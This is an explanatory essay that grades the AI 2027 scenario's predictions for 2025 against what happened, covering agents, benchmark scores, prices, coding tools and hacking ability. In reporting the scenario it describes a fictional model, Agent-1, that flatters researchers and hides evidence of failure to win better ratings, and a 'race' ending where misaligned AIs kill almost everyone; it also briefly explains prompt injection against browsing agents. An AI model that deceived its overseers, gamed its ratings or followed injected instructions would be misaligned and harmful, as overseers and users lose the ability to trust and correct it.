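# How the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 compared with what happened

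## What AI 2027 is and what it said about 2025

*AI 2027* is an almost month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 and beyond. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it as a website on 3 April 2025, through the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The scenario follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until, in December 2027, they outperform the best humans at every cognitive task.

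The chapters set in 2025 are much tamer. They describe a company that spends record sums on datacenters, and AI agents that impress in demonstrations but often fail in use. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

The authors said their goal was predictive accuracy, and that they wanted people to be able to judge years later who had been right. The 2025 chapters were the first part anyone could check against events. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, reviewed the scenario for the New York Times column that The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He said the scenario did not seem grounded in scientific evidence.

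### Who wrote it, and how

Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an AI policy group. Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, handled the forecasts about chips and security. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

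The work took more than a year. In an August 2026 interview on episode *50* of the podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled writing a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then wrote each later period by asking what would plausibly follow, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that version and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a developing situation as a group, and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work.

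AI 2027 is so detailed that some of it was bound to be wrong, and its authors knew this. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose the most likely option on the big questions (when, how fast, how governments react) and then filled in details that they considered individually unlikely. For instance, they gave the goals that the fictional AIs end up with perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

They also could not pick the most likely event for every month, because the resulting story would be too calm. If each month has a 3% chance of something very strange, the best guess for any single month is that nothing strange happens, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thought in hindsight that their scenario was probably still too calm.

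### The forecast of 2021

One good reason to take the exercise seriously was that Kokotajlo had done it before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he posted *What 2026 looks like*, which used the same method. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as settled, used it as the basis for 2023, and so on.

He predicted that in 2022 people would enjoy chatbots but find them erratic. In 2023 the hype would be "insane" and the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. By 2024 the United States and China would be fighting over chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025 developers would lose interest in making models bigger and work on making them run longer before answering, in groups of cooperating models that he called bureaucracies. AI assistants would finally become useful in 2026.

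Much of this resembles what happened. Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, listed the exceptions: the chip controls came in 2022, an AI held its own against humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025, and the predicted flood of AI propaganda never arrived. Alexander co-wrote the new scenario, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but Kokotajlo conceded more when he reviewed the old forecast in an interview, Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had expected new chip factories too soon. He had also expected agents to grow out of game-playing, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. He had predicted that chatbots would have hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, and he put the real number in the billions. He admitted that some of his predictions lacked the numbers needed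 to grade them.

When asked how much this record should raise confidence in *AI 2027*, he told Asterisk, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The newer scenario covers fewer years but includes more technological upheavals. Its 2025 chapters extend only about nine months past publication and don't depend on any upheaval, so the 2021 record is decent evidence for them and much weaker evidence for the later chapters.

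### The two chapters about 2025

The first chapter, "Stumbling Agents", covers mid-2025. Companies advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants. A user can tell one to order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet, and it checks with the user before it buys anything. These agents are better than Operator, the browser-using agent that OpenAI already offered, but they struggle to win many users. In the week the scenario was published, the New York Times columnist wrote that the AI tools of the day could barely order a burrito without getting stuck.

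Out of public view, specialized agents are starting to change the coding and research professions. Coding agents take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and make substantial changes to software on their own, sometimes saving hours or even days. Research agents spend half an hour searching the internet to answer one question. Both kinds are still unreliable, and social media fills up with stories of tasks they hilariously bungled. The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies find a use for them anyway.

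The second chapter, "The World's Most Expensive AI", introduces OpenBrain, a fictional AI company that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The authors invented it to avoid singling out a real company. OpenBrain's latest public model is Agent-0. The company is building the largest datacenters in the world, which will let it train a model with ten times the computation used for Agent-0, and its rivals are also spending heavily on datacenters.

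OpenBrain focuses on building AIs that speed up AI research, because it wants to beat its American competitors and China, whose leading company in the story is DeepCent. By the end of 2025, OpenBrain has Agent-1, an internal model that is good at many things and great at helping with research. The company keeps retraining and patching Agent-1, so the model has no clear finished version.

The training that taught Agent-1 to code and browse also made it a good hacker, and the model could give real help to a terrorist designing a bioweapon. OpenBrain assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse such requests. The company has trained it on a written list of rules and principles, the "Spec", but nobody can inspect the network to confirm that the training worked, so the safety team can only watch how the model behaves. Agent-1 often flatters the researchers, and in a few rigged demonstrations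 it hides evidence that it failed at a task in order to get a better rating. In ordinary use, the bizarre outbursts of the 2023 and 2024 chatbots have stopped.

### From there to superintelligence

In early 2026, Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, and each later model speeds up the work on the next. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, Agent-3 fully automates coding in March, and by December OpenBrain has superintelligence. The story splits into a "race" ending, in which AIs that do not share human goals kill almost everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humans keep control.

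This plot depends on the *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the scenario's supplements, gives the exact definition. A company must be able to run thirty agents for every human research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing budget, and each agent must complete coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers would have 15,000 such agents, and a job that took its best engineer a month would take one of them a day. The definition covers building and running experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

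*Takeoff* is the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, and in the scenario it lasts nine months. The scenario assumes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does research faster, which yields more capable AI. Diminishing returns work against this loop as the easier discoveries run out, and so does the limited supply of computing power for experiments. To date the milestones, the authors estimated how long humans alone would need to get from each one to the next, then shortened that time by the speed-up they expected from AI. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they depicted.

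### Where the checkable claims are

The scenario's main text is mostly descriptive, with lines such as the one about agents that are "impressive in theory" and unreliable in practice. Many of the numbers needed to grade it are in footnotes. For example, a footnote to the line about assistants struggling for users predicts a score of 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a desktop computer. (A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.) Some footnotes are easy to miss, such as the one forecasting AI companies' revenue growth during 2025, which is attached to a sentence in a chapter about 2026.

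A panel beside the text shows further figures, including OpenBrain's revenue and AI's electricity use, and updates them as the reader scrolls through the months. Five research supplements, listed on AI 2027's *Research* page, support the scenario. They cover computing power, when a superhuman coder might arrive, takeoff, the goals AIs might acquire, and security against theft.

The AI 2027 story was only partly based on its supplements. Lifland told AXRP that Dean did most of the computing forecast early and the team used its numbers in the scenario. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story by a year would have required extensive rewriting, and they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. A correct figure for computing power therefore supports the model that produced it, but accurate dates in the story would be weaker evidence for the timelines model, because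 the dates did not come from it.

*AI 2027* calls its forecast through the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows", partly because that period is nearer and partly because of how the forecast was made. For 2025 and 2026, the authors relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI research done by AI begins to accelerate these trends, which they considered far harder to predict. A good result for 2025 is therefore evidence that the trends continued, but little evidence about whether the feedback loop works, because it has hardly started by then.

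### Why 2027, if the authors expected it later

AI 2027 is named for the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of AI that surpasses humans across the board. That year is the *mode* of their forecast. The *median* is the date by which they thought such AI more likely than not to have arrived, and mixing up the two has caused much of the confusion about the scenario.

Take an imaginary forecaster with these beliefs about when some milestone will arrive:

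| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 14% | 49% |
| 2029 | 11% | 60% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 40%, spread thinly over many years | |

The mode is 2027 because it is the most likely single year, even though this forecaster gives it only a 25% chance. The median is early 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

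Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder alongside the scenario. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to some time after 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2040. Both ranges extend further after the median than before it, as forecasts of AI milestones tend to, because a milestone can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive decades later. Three professional forecasters consulted by Lifland and Jurkovic gave a combined forecast of 2033.

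*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, gives April 2025 median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing the scenario. Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo's reasoning in 2024 was that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks in which they have to notice and correct their own mistakes, and that companies had barely begun to train them for that. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, but the team kept the story's timeline because 2027 was still his mode (the single most likely year) and, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten, because it would have been annoying to change. Alexander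 suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about one future in five would move as quickly.

The original website mentioned the longer medians in a footnote that many readers missed. In November 2025 the authors added a paragraph to the introduction to make the point plainly, and in the January post they complained that several newspapers had portrayed them as confident in 2027. The newspapers had some excuse, because the New York Times column that The Star reprinted quoted Kokotajlo as predicting AIs better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so" and did not mention the longer medians.

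AI 2027 describes progress somewhat faster than the middle of its authors' combined expectations, so 2025 could have run a little behind the scenario and still gone about as they expected.

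## How to decide whether a scenario's prediction came true

How far 2025 ran behind the scenario depends partly on who is judging. In a July 2025 LessWrong post, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, wingspan (2025) estimated that the first milestones might take twice as long as predicted. In October, another LessWrong post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put the same milestones only "weeks, not months" late. Companies had released better models in between, but the two posts also used different measures.

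A grader has to choose which claims to count, when the deadline falls, where to start measuring and how to express a miss. It is best to make these choices before looking at the results, because a grader who has seen them may be tempted to pick rules that give the answer they want. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an earlier essay that predicted AGI by 2027, lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

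Kokotajlo and his co-authors changed their rules between gradings. In August 2026, their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions because they were old. That makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it also removed one of the scenario's clearer misses.

### Which claims to count

In May 2025, a month after the scenario was published, a community tracker of its predictions showed "100% accuracy", but wingspan objected that the claims marked as correct were obvious, very general or already true in April. For example, OpenAI had launched Operator in January for subscribers who paid $200 a month, so the prediction that the best agents would cost hundreds of dollars a month could hardly turn out false. In its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project team conceded the same about the passage on the Spec, the written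 rules for Agent-1.

wingspan preferred to grade only numbers. The mid-2025 chapter has two, a score of 65% on OSWorld and a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that a model must fix so that hidden tests pass. Numbers can clearly fail, but two benchmark scores are a thin basis for a verdict, and wingspan accepted that slow progress on a benchmark need not mean slow progress in agents. The descriptive claims cover things the benchmarks miss, such as whether people actually use the agents. They deserve a grade of their own, without the ones that were true from the start.

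Some claims are specific enough to be wrong but impossible to check. In the scenario, for instance, Agent-1 is an internal model that the public never sees in 2025. *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, leaves out claims of this kind.

How undecided claims are counted can also change a score a lot. The maintainer of a later and more careful tracker described it in *AI 2027 Tracker* in April 2026. The tracker follows 53 predictions from all years of the scenario and lists 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The 27 are 51% of all predictions, 61% of the testable ones and 87% of those with a clear verdict. Scores can also depend on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, got 48% of its own 69 graded forecasts right on a strict count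 and 57% with half credit for partial hits.

### When the deadline falls

The scenario dates its first chapter "mid-2025", which most people would read as around the end of June. In a comment on wingspan's post, Lifland said the team meant the end of August, two-thirds of the way through the year. He apologized for not having said so and agreed that the middle of the period was also a natural reading.

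The panel beside the scenario's text starts at August 2025, which is some evidence that he didn't move the deadline after the fact. August also fits the way the scenario divides a year into early, middle and late parts. It is the better deadline for judging what the authors meant, but June is fairer to a reader who had only the words "mid-2025" to go on.

A two-month difference in the deadline matters a great deal here. The scenario was published on 3 April, 88 days before the end of June and 150 days before the end of August. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, so it counts only under the later deadline. wingspan pointed out that on such a short forecast, a company could change the result by delaying a launch for a month for marketing reasons.

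### Where to start measuring

Measuring how fast a score rose requires a starting value. The scenario gave one for OSWorld, Operator's 38%, but none for SWE-bench Verified. Aaron Staley noted in a comment on wingspan's post that the best scores on the public leaderboard in April were between 62.4% and 65%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 70.3%, but with extra computation to make several attempts and choose among them. The AI Futures Project later used 72% as the starting value.

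Its best actual score for mid-2025 was 74.5%. The choice of starting value determines how much of the predicted rise that represents:

| Starting value | Predicted rise to 85% | Share of the rise achieved at 74.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 62.4% | 22.6 points | 54% |
| 65% | 20 points | 48% |
| 70.3% | 14.7 points | 29% |
| 72% | 13 points | 19% |

The starting and later scores should also be measured under the same test conditions. If the April score allows repeated attempts, the August score should too. With repeated attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 had already reached 80.2%, about two-thirds of the way from 70.3% to the predicted 85%.

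Predictions are harder to judge when nobody can observe the starting value. After publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up research, for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is now about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Uplift therefore barely moved if measured from the original starting value, but rose noticeably if measured from the corrected one. In a comment on its grading, the group suggested that the first result was "arguably" unfairly harsh on the scenario. The original value is the right one for judging whether the world has reached the predicted level, but the corrected value is better for judging how fast it is moving.

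### Gap, delay and pace

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40% on 1 April, and a scenario published that day predicts 70% by 1 September, five months later. On 1 September the best score is 60%. A new model reaches 70% on 1 October, six months after publication.

The starting score is *s*, the target is *g*, and the actual score at the deadline is *a*. *T* is the number of months from publication to the deadline, and *R* is the number of months until a model reaches the target.

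| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the deadline | g − a | 70 − 60 = 10 points |
| Delay | R − T | 6 − 5 = 1 month |
| Pace of progress | (a − s) / (g − s) | 20 / 30 = 0.67 |

The pace is the actual speed divided by the predicted speed. Here it is 4 points a month divided by 6, or about 0.67. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

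Progress can be correctly described as ten points short of the forecast, a month late, or a third slower than predicted. A grader who wants to be kind will tend to quote the one-month delay because it makes the forecast look most accurate.

The gap between the predicted and actual values can be calculated on the day of the deadline, without a starting value. But a ten-point gap is a large miss if the scenario predicted a rise of twelve points and a small one if it predicted a rise of fifty. A gap in points also can't be compared with a gap in dollars of revenue.

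The delay is easy to understand and works for any quantity, but the grader can't measure it until the target is reached, and a benchmark may go out of use before then. A one-month delay is also a more serious error in a five-month forecast than in a five-year one.

The pace makes very different predictions comparable, which is why the AI Futures Project used it to combine them. But it depends heavily on the starting value, as the SWE-bench figures show, and becomes erratic when the predicted change is small. For anything that grows by doubling, such as revenue, counting doublings makes more sense. If a company was predicted to quadruple its revenue and only doubled it, the pace is one half in doublings but one third in dollars.

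Pace can also be measured by time, as T / R, which in the example gives 5 / 6, or 0.83. This agrees with the other version only if progress follows a straight line. Here it did not, because a new model arrived soon after the deadline and made up the whole shortfall at once.

The pace seems to give new dates for the rest of the scenario. wingspan doubled the length of the whole timeline and moved self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029, but called the exercise highly speculative. Lifland agreed that the early results were a reason to expect slightly longer timelines, but thought a few data points could not justify much more than that.

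The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. In the discussion under *Checking in on AI-2027*, the poster supposed that progress was 33% slower than in the scenario, and moved events from 21 months after publication to 28. But at two-thirds of the speed, the same progress takes one and a half times as long, so the events would come after 31.5 months, in November 2027 instead of August.

Even if the arithmetic is correct, estimating a speed assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a faster or slower pace. The AI Futures Project therefore first checks whether events are "roughly on track" or heading somewhere else, and estimates a speed only if they are on track.

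### Grading a scenario that is faster than its authors expected

A pace below 1 is evidence against the scenario's dates, but not necessarily against its authors' forecasts, because their median dates were later. The scenario places the superhuman coder 23 months after publication. Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, about 39 and 63 months after publication, counting to the middle of each year. If progress ran at a constant speed, those medians would correspond to paces of roughly 0.6 and 0.4.

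By this reasoning, a pace of 0.6 in 2025 would count against the March 2027 date and match what Jurkovic expected. That is too lenient if the forecasters expected the delays to come later. Someone who expected the superhuman coder in 2030 because of obstacles that appear in 2027 would still have expected 2025 to go roughly on schedule. In the discussion under *Checking in on AI-2027*, Lifland described the scenario as the team's best guess at the path, given the date it depicts for AGI. The 2025 numbers came mostly from extending existing trends, which were the same whichever year a forecaster favored, so a shortfall in 2025 is a real error, even if a modest one.

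### Whether a chain of likely steps runs too fast

One commenter in that discussion argued that the scenario's method makes its timeline too fast. If a writer repeatedly asks what is most likely to happen next, and gives each step its most likely duration, the total will usually be too short, because a step can finish very late but only a little early, since it can't take less than zero time.

In an invented story of ten independent steps, each step has a 20% chance of taking one month, a 40% chance of taking two, a 25% chance of taking four and a 15% chance of taking ten. If the story gives every step its most likely duration, two months, it lasts 20 months. But the average step takes 3.5 months, so the average total is 35 months. The chance of finishing all ten steps within 20 months is only about 4%.

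Lifland replied that the team had not worked this way. When he called 2027 the mode, he meant only that it was the most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive. He said "most likely" has no clear meaning for most other choices in the story, because it depends on how one divides the possibilities. For example, the team expected some algorithmic breakthroughs before the superhuman coder, so it picked the most likely candidates, even though no particular breakthrough was likely in any given month. In general, the team combined what felt most likely at each point with what made the whole trajectory plausible.

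This is a good answer to the charge that they simply added up the most likely duration of each step. It doesn't show that the finished schedule was free of the bias, since a story with few accidents will still tend to predict events too early. But the argument does little to excuse a miss in 2025, because a benchmark forecast for August is a single five-month step, with no long chain in which delays can build up. The argument matters more for anyone who applies the pace of 2025 to later years, where many more steps remain and each can go badly wrong.

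### What other people expected of 2025

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, went through the scenario chapter by chapter in April 2025 and agreed fully with its account of the middle of that year. This is not surprising, since Harms shared many of the worries behind the scenario. But a skeptic who commented under *Checking in on AI-2027* expected much the same technical progress until the start of 2027. The skeptic began to disagree with the scenario at Agent-2, when AI research comes close to running itself.

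When a scenario's believers and skeptics both expect a prediction to come true, a hit does little to settle their dispute, and a miss tells a grader more. Suppose a believer gives some claim about 2025 a 90% chance and a skeptic gives it 80%. If the claim comes true, the odds in favor of the believer's view rise by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. If it fails, they fall by half, since 0.1 / 0.2 is 0.5.

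The most useful claims to check are those people disagreed about beforehand. For example, the scenario depicts one company leading its rivals by three months or more in late 2025, which Harms thought was very wrong.

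## How well the description of 2025's agents held up

Most of the "Stumbling Agents" chapter came true, although several of its claims were almost certain to. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project team graded the text passage by passage and rated its account of the agents correct or broadly accurate. Outside graders mostly accepted the facts but disagreed about how much credit the predictions deserved. The scenario's claims about late 2025 concern more dangerous abilities and are harder to judge, partly because they are vaguer and the best evidence on hacking appeared only in 2026.

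### Assistants for errands

The closest real product to the scenario's burrito-ordering assistant was ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator with deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, and it used its own virtual computer. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) suggests asking it to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four", a task very close to ordering a burrito. Other suggestions include booking trips and updating spreadsheets with new financial data. The post never uses the scenario's term "personal assistant", but this difference is minor.

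In *AI 2027*, agents check with the user before they buy anything. A footnote explains that most people are reluctant at first to allow purchases without oversight, and that automatic small purchases become normal only over the next few years. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask first. In tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, the agent asked before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It asked before 91% of all actions that should have required permission, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate.

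OpenAI had a security reason for these checks as well as nervous customers. In an attack called *prompt injection*, hidden instructions on a web page can direct an agent to send private data to an attacker or to do something harmful on a site where the user has logged in. A request for confirmation gives the user a chance to stop it. The prediction was right but easy to make, because the version of Operator that OpenAI was already selling in April asked for permission at almost the same rate, 90.8%.

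It was much less certain whether people would use such agents. AI 2027 predicted that they would struggle to attract users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected 2025 to bring the first agents that could join the workforce and noticeably change what companies produce. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use its new agent. Around its launch, the agent peaked at four million paying users a week, which was about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying users but only 0.6% of its 680 million weekly users. A few months later, it had fewer than one million paying users a week, and OpenAI had halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion.

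The usage figures come from a single unnamed person with knowledge of the product. OpenAI's restrictions kept the numbers down: only paying customers had access, most of them got 40 messages a month, and much of Europe had to wait. Those restrictions can't explain the later fall, because they already applied at the peak. The unnamed person said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cited speed, reliability and security problems as contributing factors. OpenAI had noticed earlier that many of the requests people gave Operator suited deep research better, because those users wanted information more than they wanted a task done for them.

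The AI Futures Project graded the whole passage as correct. *Checking in on AI-2027* reached a similar verdict in October 2025, noting that agents could buy from Shopify and Etsy shops but not yet from DoorDash, the delivery service in the burrito example. The usage claim deserves the most credit, because OpenAI expected the opposite and knew its own product far better than the authors did. Even so, the credit should be only moderate, since most new products fail to catch on.

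### Impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in use

A company can fill a launch video with only the runs that worked, so an agent can look good in an advertisement and still be a nuisance to use. Long tasks are especially difficult because mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error will finish a ten-step errand about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a thirty-step errand only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰).

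OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent support both halves of the authors' description. The company gave the agent a set of professional tasks, such as analyzing the competition among urgent-care providers, and asked experts to compare the results with work by top human performers. The agent did as well or better in roughly half of the cases. On several narrower tests it failed often:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
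|---|---|---|
| Editing real-world spreadsheets correctly | 45.5% | Humans: 71.3% |
| Finding hard-to-find information online | 68.9% | Deep research: 51.5% |
| Resisting hidden instructions to fetch and leak private data | 67% | Two versions of Operator: 58% and 75% |

The spreadsheet result comes from SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 editing tasks, and is directly relevant because one of the scenario's two example errands involves a spreadsheet. Microsoft's Copilot in Excel scored 20% on the same benchmark. ChatGPT agent did far better but still failed more than half of the tasks, which closely matches the scenario's description of agents as "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable".

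The figure for hidden instructions is less damning than it looks, because it covers the model alone, without the monitors and confirmation requests that OpenAI added. All of these figures also come from OpenAI's tests of its own product. That is a reason to discount the good results but not the poor ones, which OpenAI had no commercial motive to exaggerate.

The prediction that social media would fill up with stories of hilariously bungled tasks is hard to grade. People had been sharing such stories about chatbots for years, and AI 2027 doesn't specify how many there would have to be for the prediction to count as correct.

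They graded the passage on unreliability as "broadly accurate", but thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected. Opinion among programmers changed at the end of the year. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Wiblin was not fully persuaded, because models still struggled with complex tasks in the real world.

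Karpathy's change of mind fits the scenario's schedule fairly well. In early 2026, OpenBrain releases Agent-1, which is more reliable than earlier agents. "AI 2027" compares it to a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management. An improvement in December 2025 therefore doesn't count against the mid-2025 description, though "unreliable" described coding agents better in July than at the end of the year.

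### What the agents cost

The claim that the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month was already true when the scenario came out. Its footnote lists April 2025 prices of $200 a month for OpenAI's Pro plan and $500 a month for Devin, an AI coding agent.

The claim was less clearly true by July, because ChatGPT agent also came with much cheaper plans. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* listed the Plus plan at $20 a month and the Team plan at $30, each with 40 agent messages a month. Pro cost $180 more than Plus and included 400 messages. Counting only the agent, Plus and Pro both cost 50 cents a message. There is no sign that Pro subscribers got a better agent.

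A footnote in AI 2027 was closer to what happened than the main text was. AI 2027 predicted there that the best systems would keep getting more expensive, while the cost of any given level of ability would fall about 50-fold a year on average, or about sevenfold in six months. OpenAI's cheapest plan with a computer-using agent went from $200 to $20 in about that time, a tenfold drop, and the agent had improved. The comparison is rough, because a subscription price is not the cost of a task and the $20 plan had a tight limit on use. Still, ordinary customers could afford an agent, which someone who read only the main text would not have expected.

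### Coding and research agents

AI 2027 predicted that specialized agents for coding and research would do better in 2025 than agents that run errands, and would "function more like employees".

The strongest evidence for the scenario's description of coding agents is the growth of Anthropic's Claude Code. By 2 September 2025, its annualized revenue was more than $500 million, or about $42 million a month, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The AI Futures Project cited these figures when it graded the passage "fairly accurate".

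OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows a similar pattern a little later. The Next Web (2026) reported, from counts that OpenAI executives had posted, that Codex passed 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and had about 8 million by the middle of July. More than a million of them used it for work outside software development. ChatGPT agent, also from OpenAI, had peaked at half Codex's July number and then lost most of its users. AI 2027 had predicted this contrast between a struggling consumer product and professional tools that spread. This is probably the chapter's best prediction, because it was more specific than "agents will improve" or "agents will disappoint", either of which would have been half wrong.

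*Checking in on AI-2027* suggested that the authors had, if anything, underestimated how widely people would already use agents in software work. wingspan was less impressed, because Devin already worked roughly this way when the scenario came out. Both points are fair. The authors named Devin as the model that other coding agents would resemble, so they correctly predicted that a rare kind of product would become common.

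AI 2027 was less accurate about how people would give the agents instructions. In their grading, its team conceded that agents had not been used especially heavily through Slack or Teams, but they thought the spirit of the prediction was correct because agents were working with increasing autonomy. The scenario gave the chat programs some weight, and in another footnote OpenBrain designs a special curriculum to teach its model to use Slack so that it fits better into companies' routines. The miss matters a little, because an agent that takes requests from colleagues in a shared chat is more like an employee than one that a single programmer starts and supervises.

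The claim that agents would sometimes save "hours or even days" is harder to confirm. Revenue shows that customers valued Claude Code, but not how much time it saved them, and people can misjudge how much time they save. A randomized trial by the evaluation group METR found that open-source developers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

AI 2027 predicted that research agents would spend half an hour searching the web. The prediction deserves little credit, because OpenAI was already selling deep research, which worked much like this, when the scenario came out in April 2025. Research agents did improve after that. ChatGPT agent scored 17.4 percentage points higher than deep research on OpenAI's test of finding obscure information online, but it still failed to find the answer almost a third of the time.

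The chapter's last claim is that many companies find ways to fit agents into their work despite these problems. One example comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's grading. The reader, who works with a team building agents for small businesses, said customers care whether the agent answers the phone at two in the morning and sounds like them, not how it does on coding benchmarks. An agent can be useful in that job long before it is reliable enough to replace an employee.

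The blog Second Thoughts stressed that businesses can find AI difficult to integrate. Lifland replied that such anecdotes should count for little compared with AI companies' revenue growth. The blog answered that the revenue was enormous for such a young technology, but oddly small if AI was as capable as its benchmark scores implied. This dispute hardly matters for grading 2025, because the prediction requires only that "many companies" manage to integrate AI, which neither side denies. It matters much more for the scenario's later chapters, in which AI spreads through the economy very quickly.

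### Agent-1 and the real models of late 2025

The second chapter, about late 2025, describes a single fictional model, Agent-1, so a grader first has to decide which real model to compare it with. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the AI Futures Project's grading. According to the reader, a graph the team published in April 2025 implies that Agent-1 can complete 80% of tasks that would take a person between 40 and 167 hours. Nothing like Agent-1 existed yet by that standard, so the reader asked how the claims about it could be mostly correct.

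The likely answer is that AI 2027 describes Agent-1 so loosely that much weaker models fit the description. For example, it calls Agent-1 "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". The authors later judged that real AIs were helping a lot with coding but not as much with other parts of AI research, and added that they had never predicted AIs would be great at all of it. A footnote in the scenario partly supports this, since it attributes Agent-1's talent mostly to OpenBrain's large stock of code and to the ease of checking automatically whether code works. But someone who read only the main text would have expected Agent-1 to be more than a good programmer.

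The authors also counted as correct their prediction that companies would "frequently" update their models, because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably continuations of the same underlying model and releases had become more frequent. One reader took "frequently" to mean daily or weekly and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. The reply, correctly, was that daily learning appears in the scenario only in early 2027, when Agent-2 starts to update every day.

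The same reader found a clearer miss that the grading had left out. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-1 to itself through the end of 2025. The reader argued that customers actually seemed to get the best coding agents only about a month after the companies had them, and cited two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out less than two and a half months apart. The reader admitted that the one-month figure was partly a guess, but the team agreed with the point and said it had forgotten to mention it.

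### Hacking

In the scenario, Agent-1's skill at hacking is a by-product of its training in coding and browsing. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was very strong at helping human hackers, but that its ability to hack on its own was unclear.

Much better evidence arrived two months later, when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matched this model to the sentence about Agent-1. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws by itself, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's testers wrote that these abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from training in hacking. Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organizations, so a gap had also started to open between what companies had and what the public could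 use. FutureSearch is not fully independent of the scenario, because its forecasters contributed to one of the supplements, but they had been more skeptical of short timelines than the main authors.

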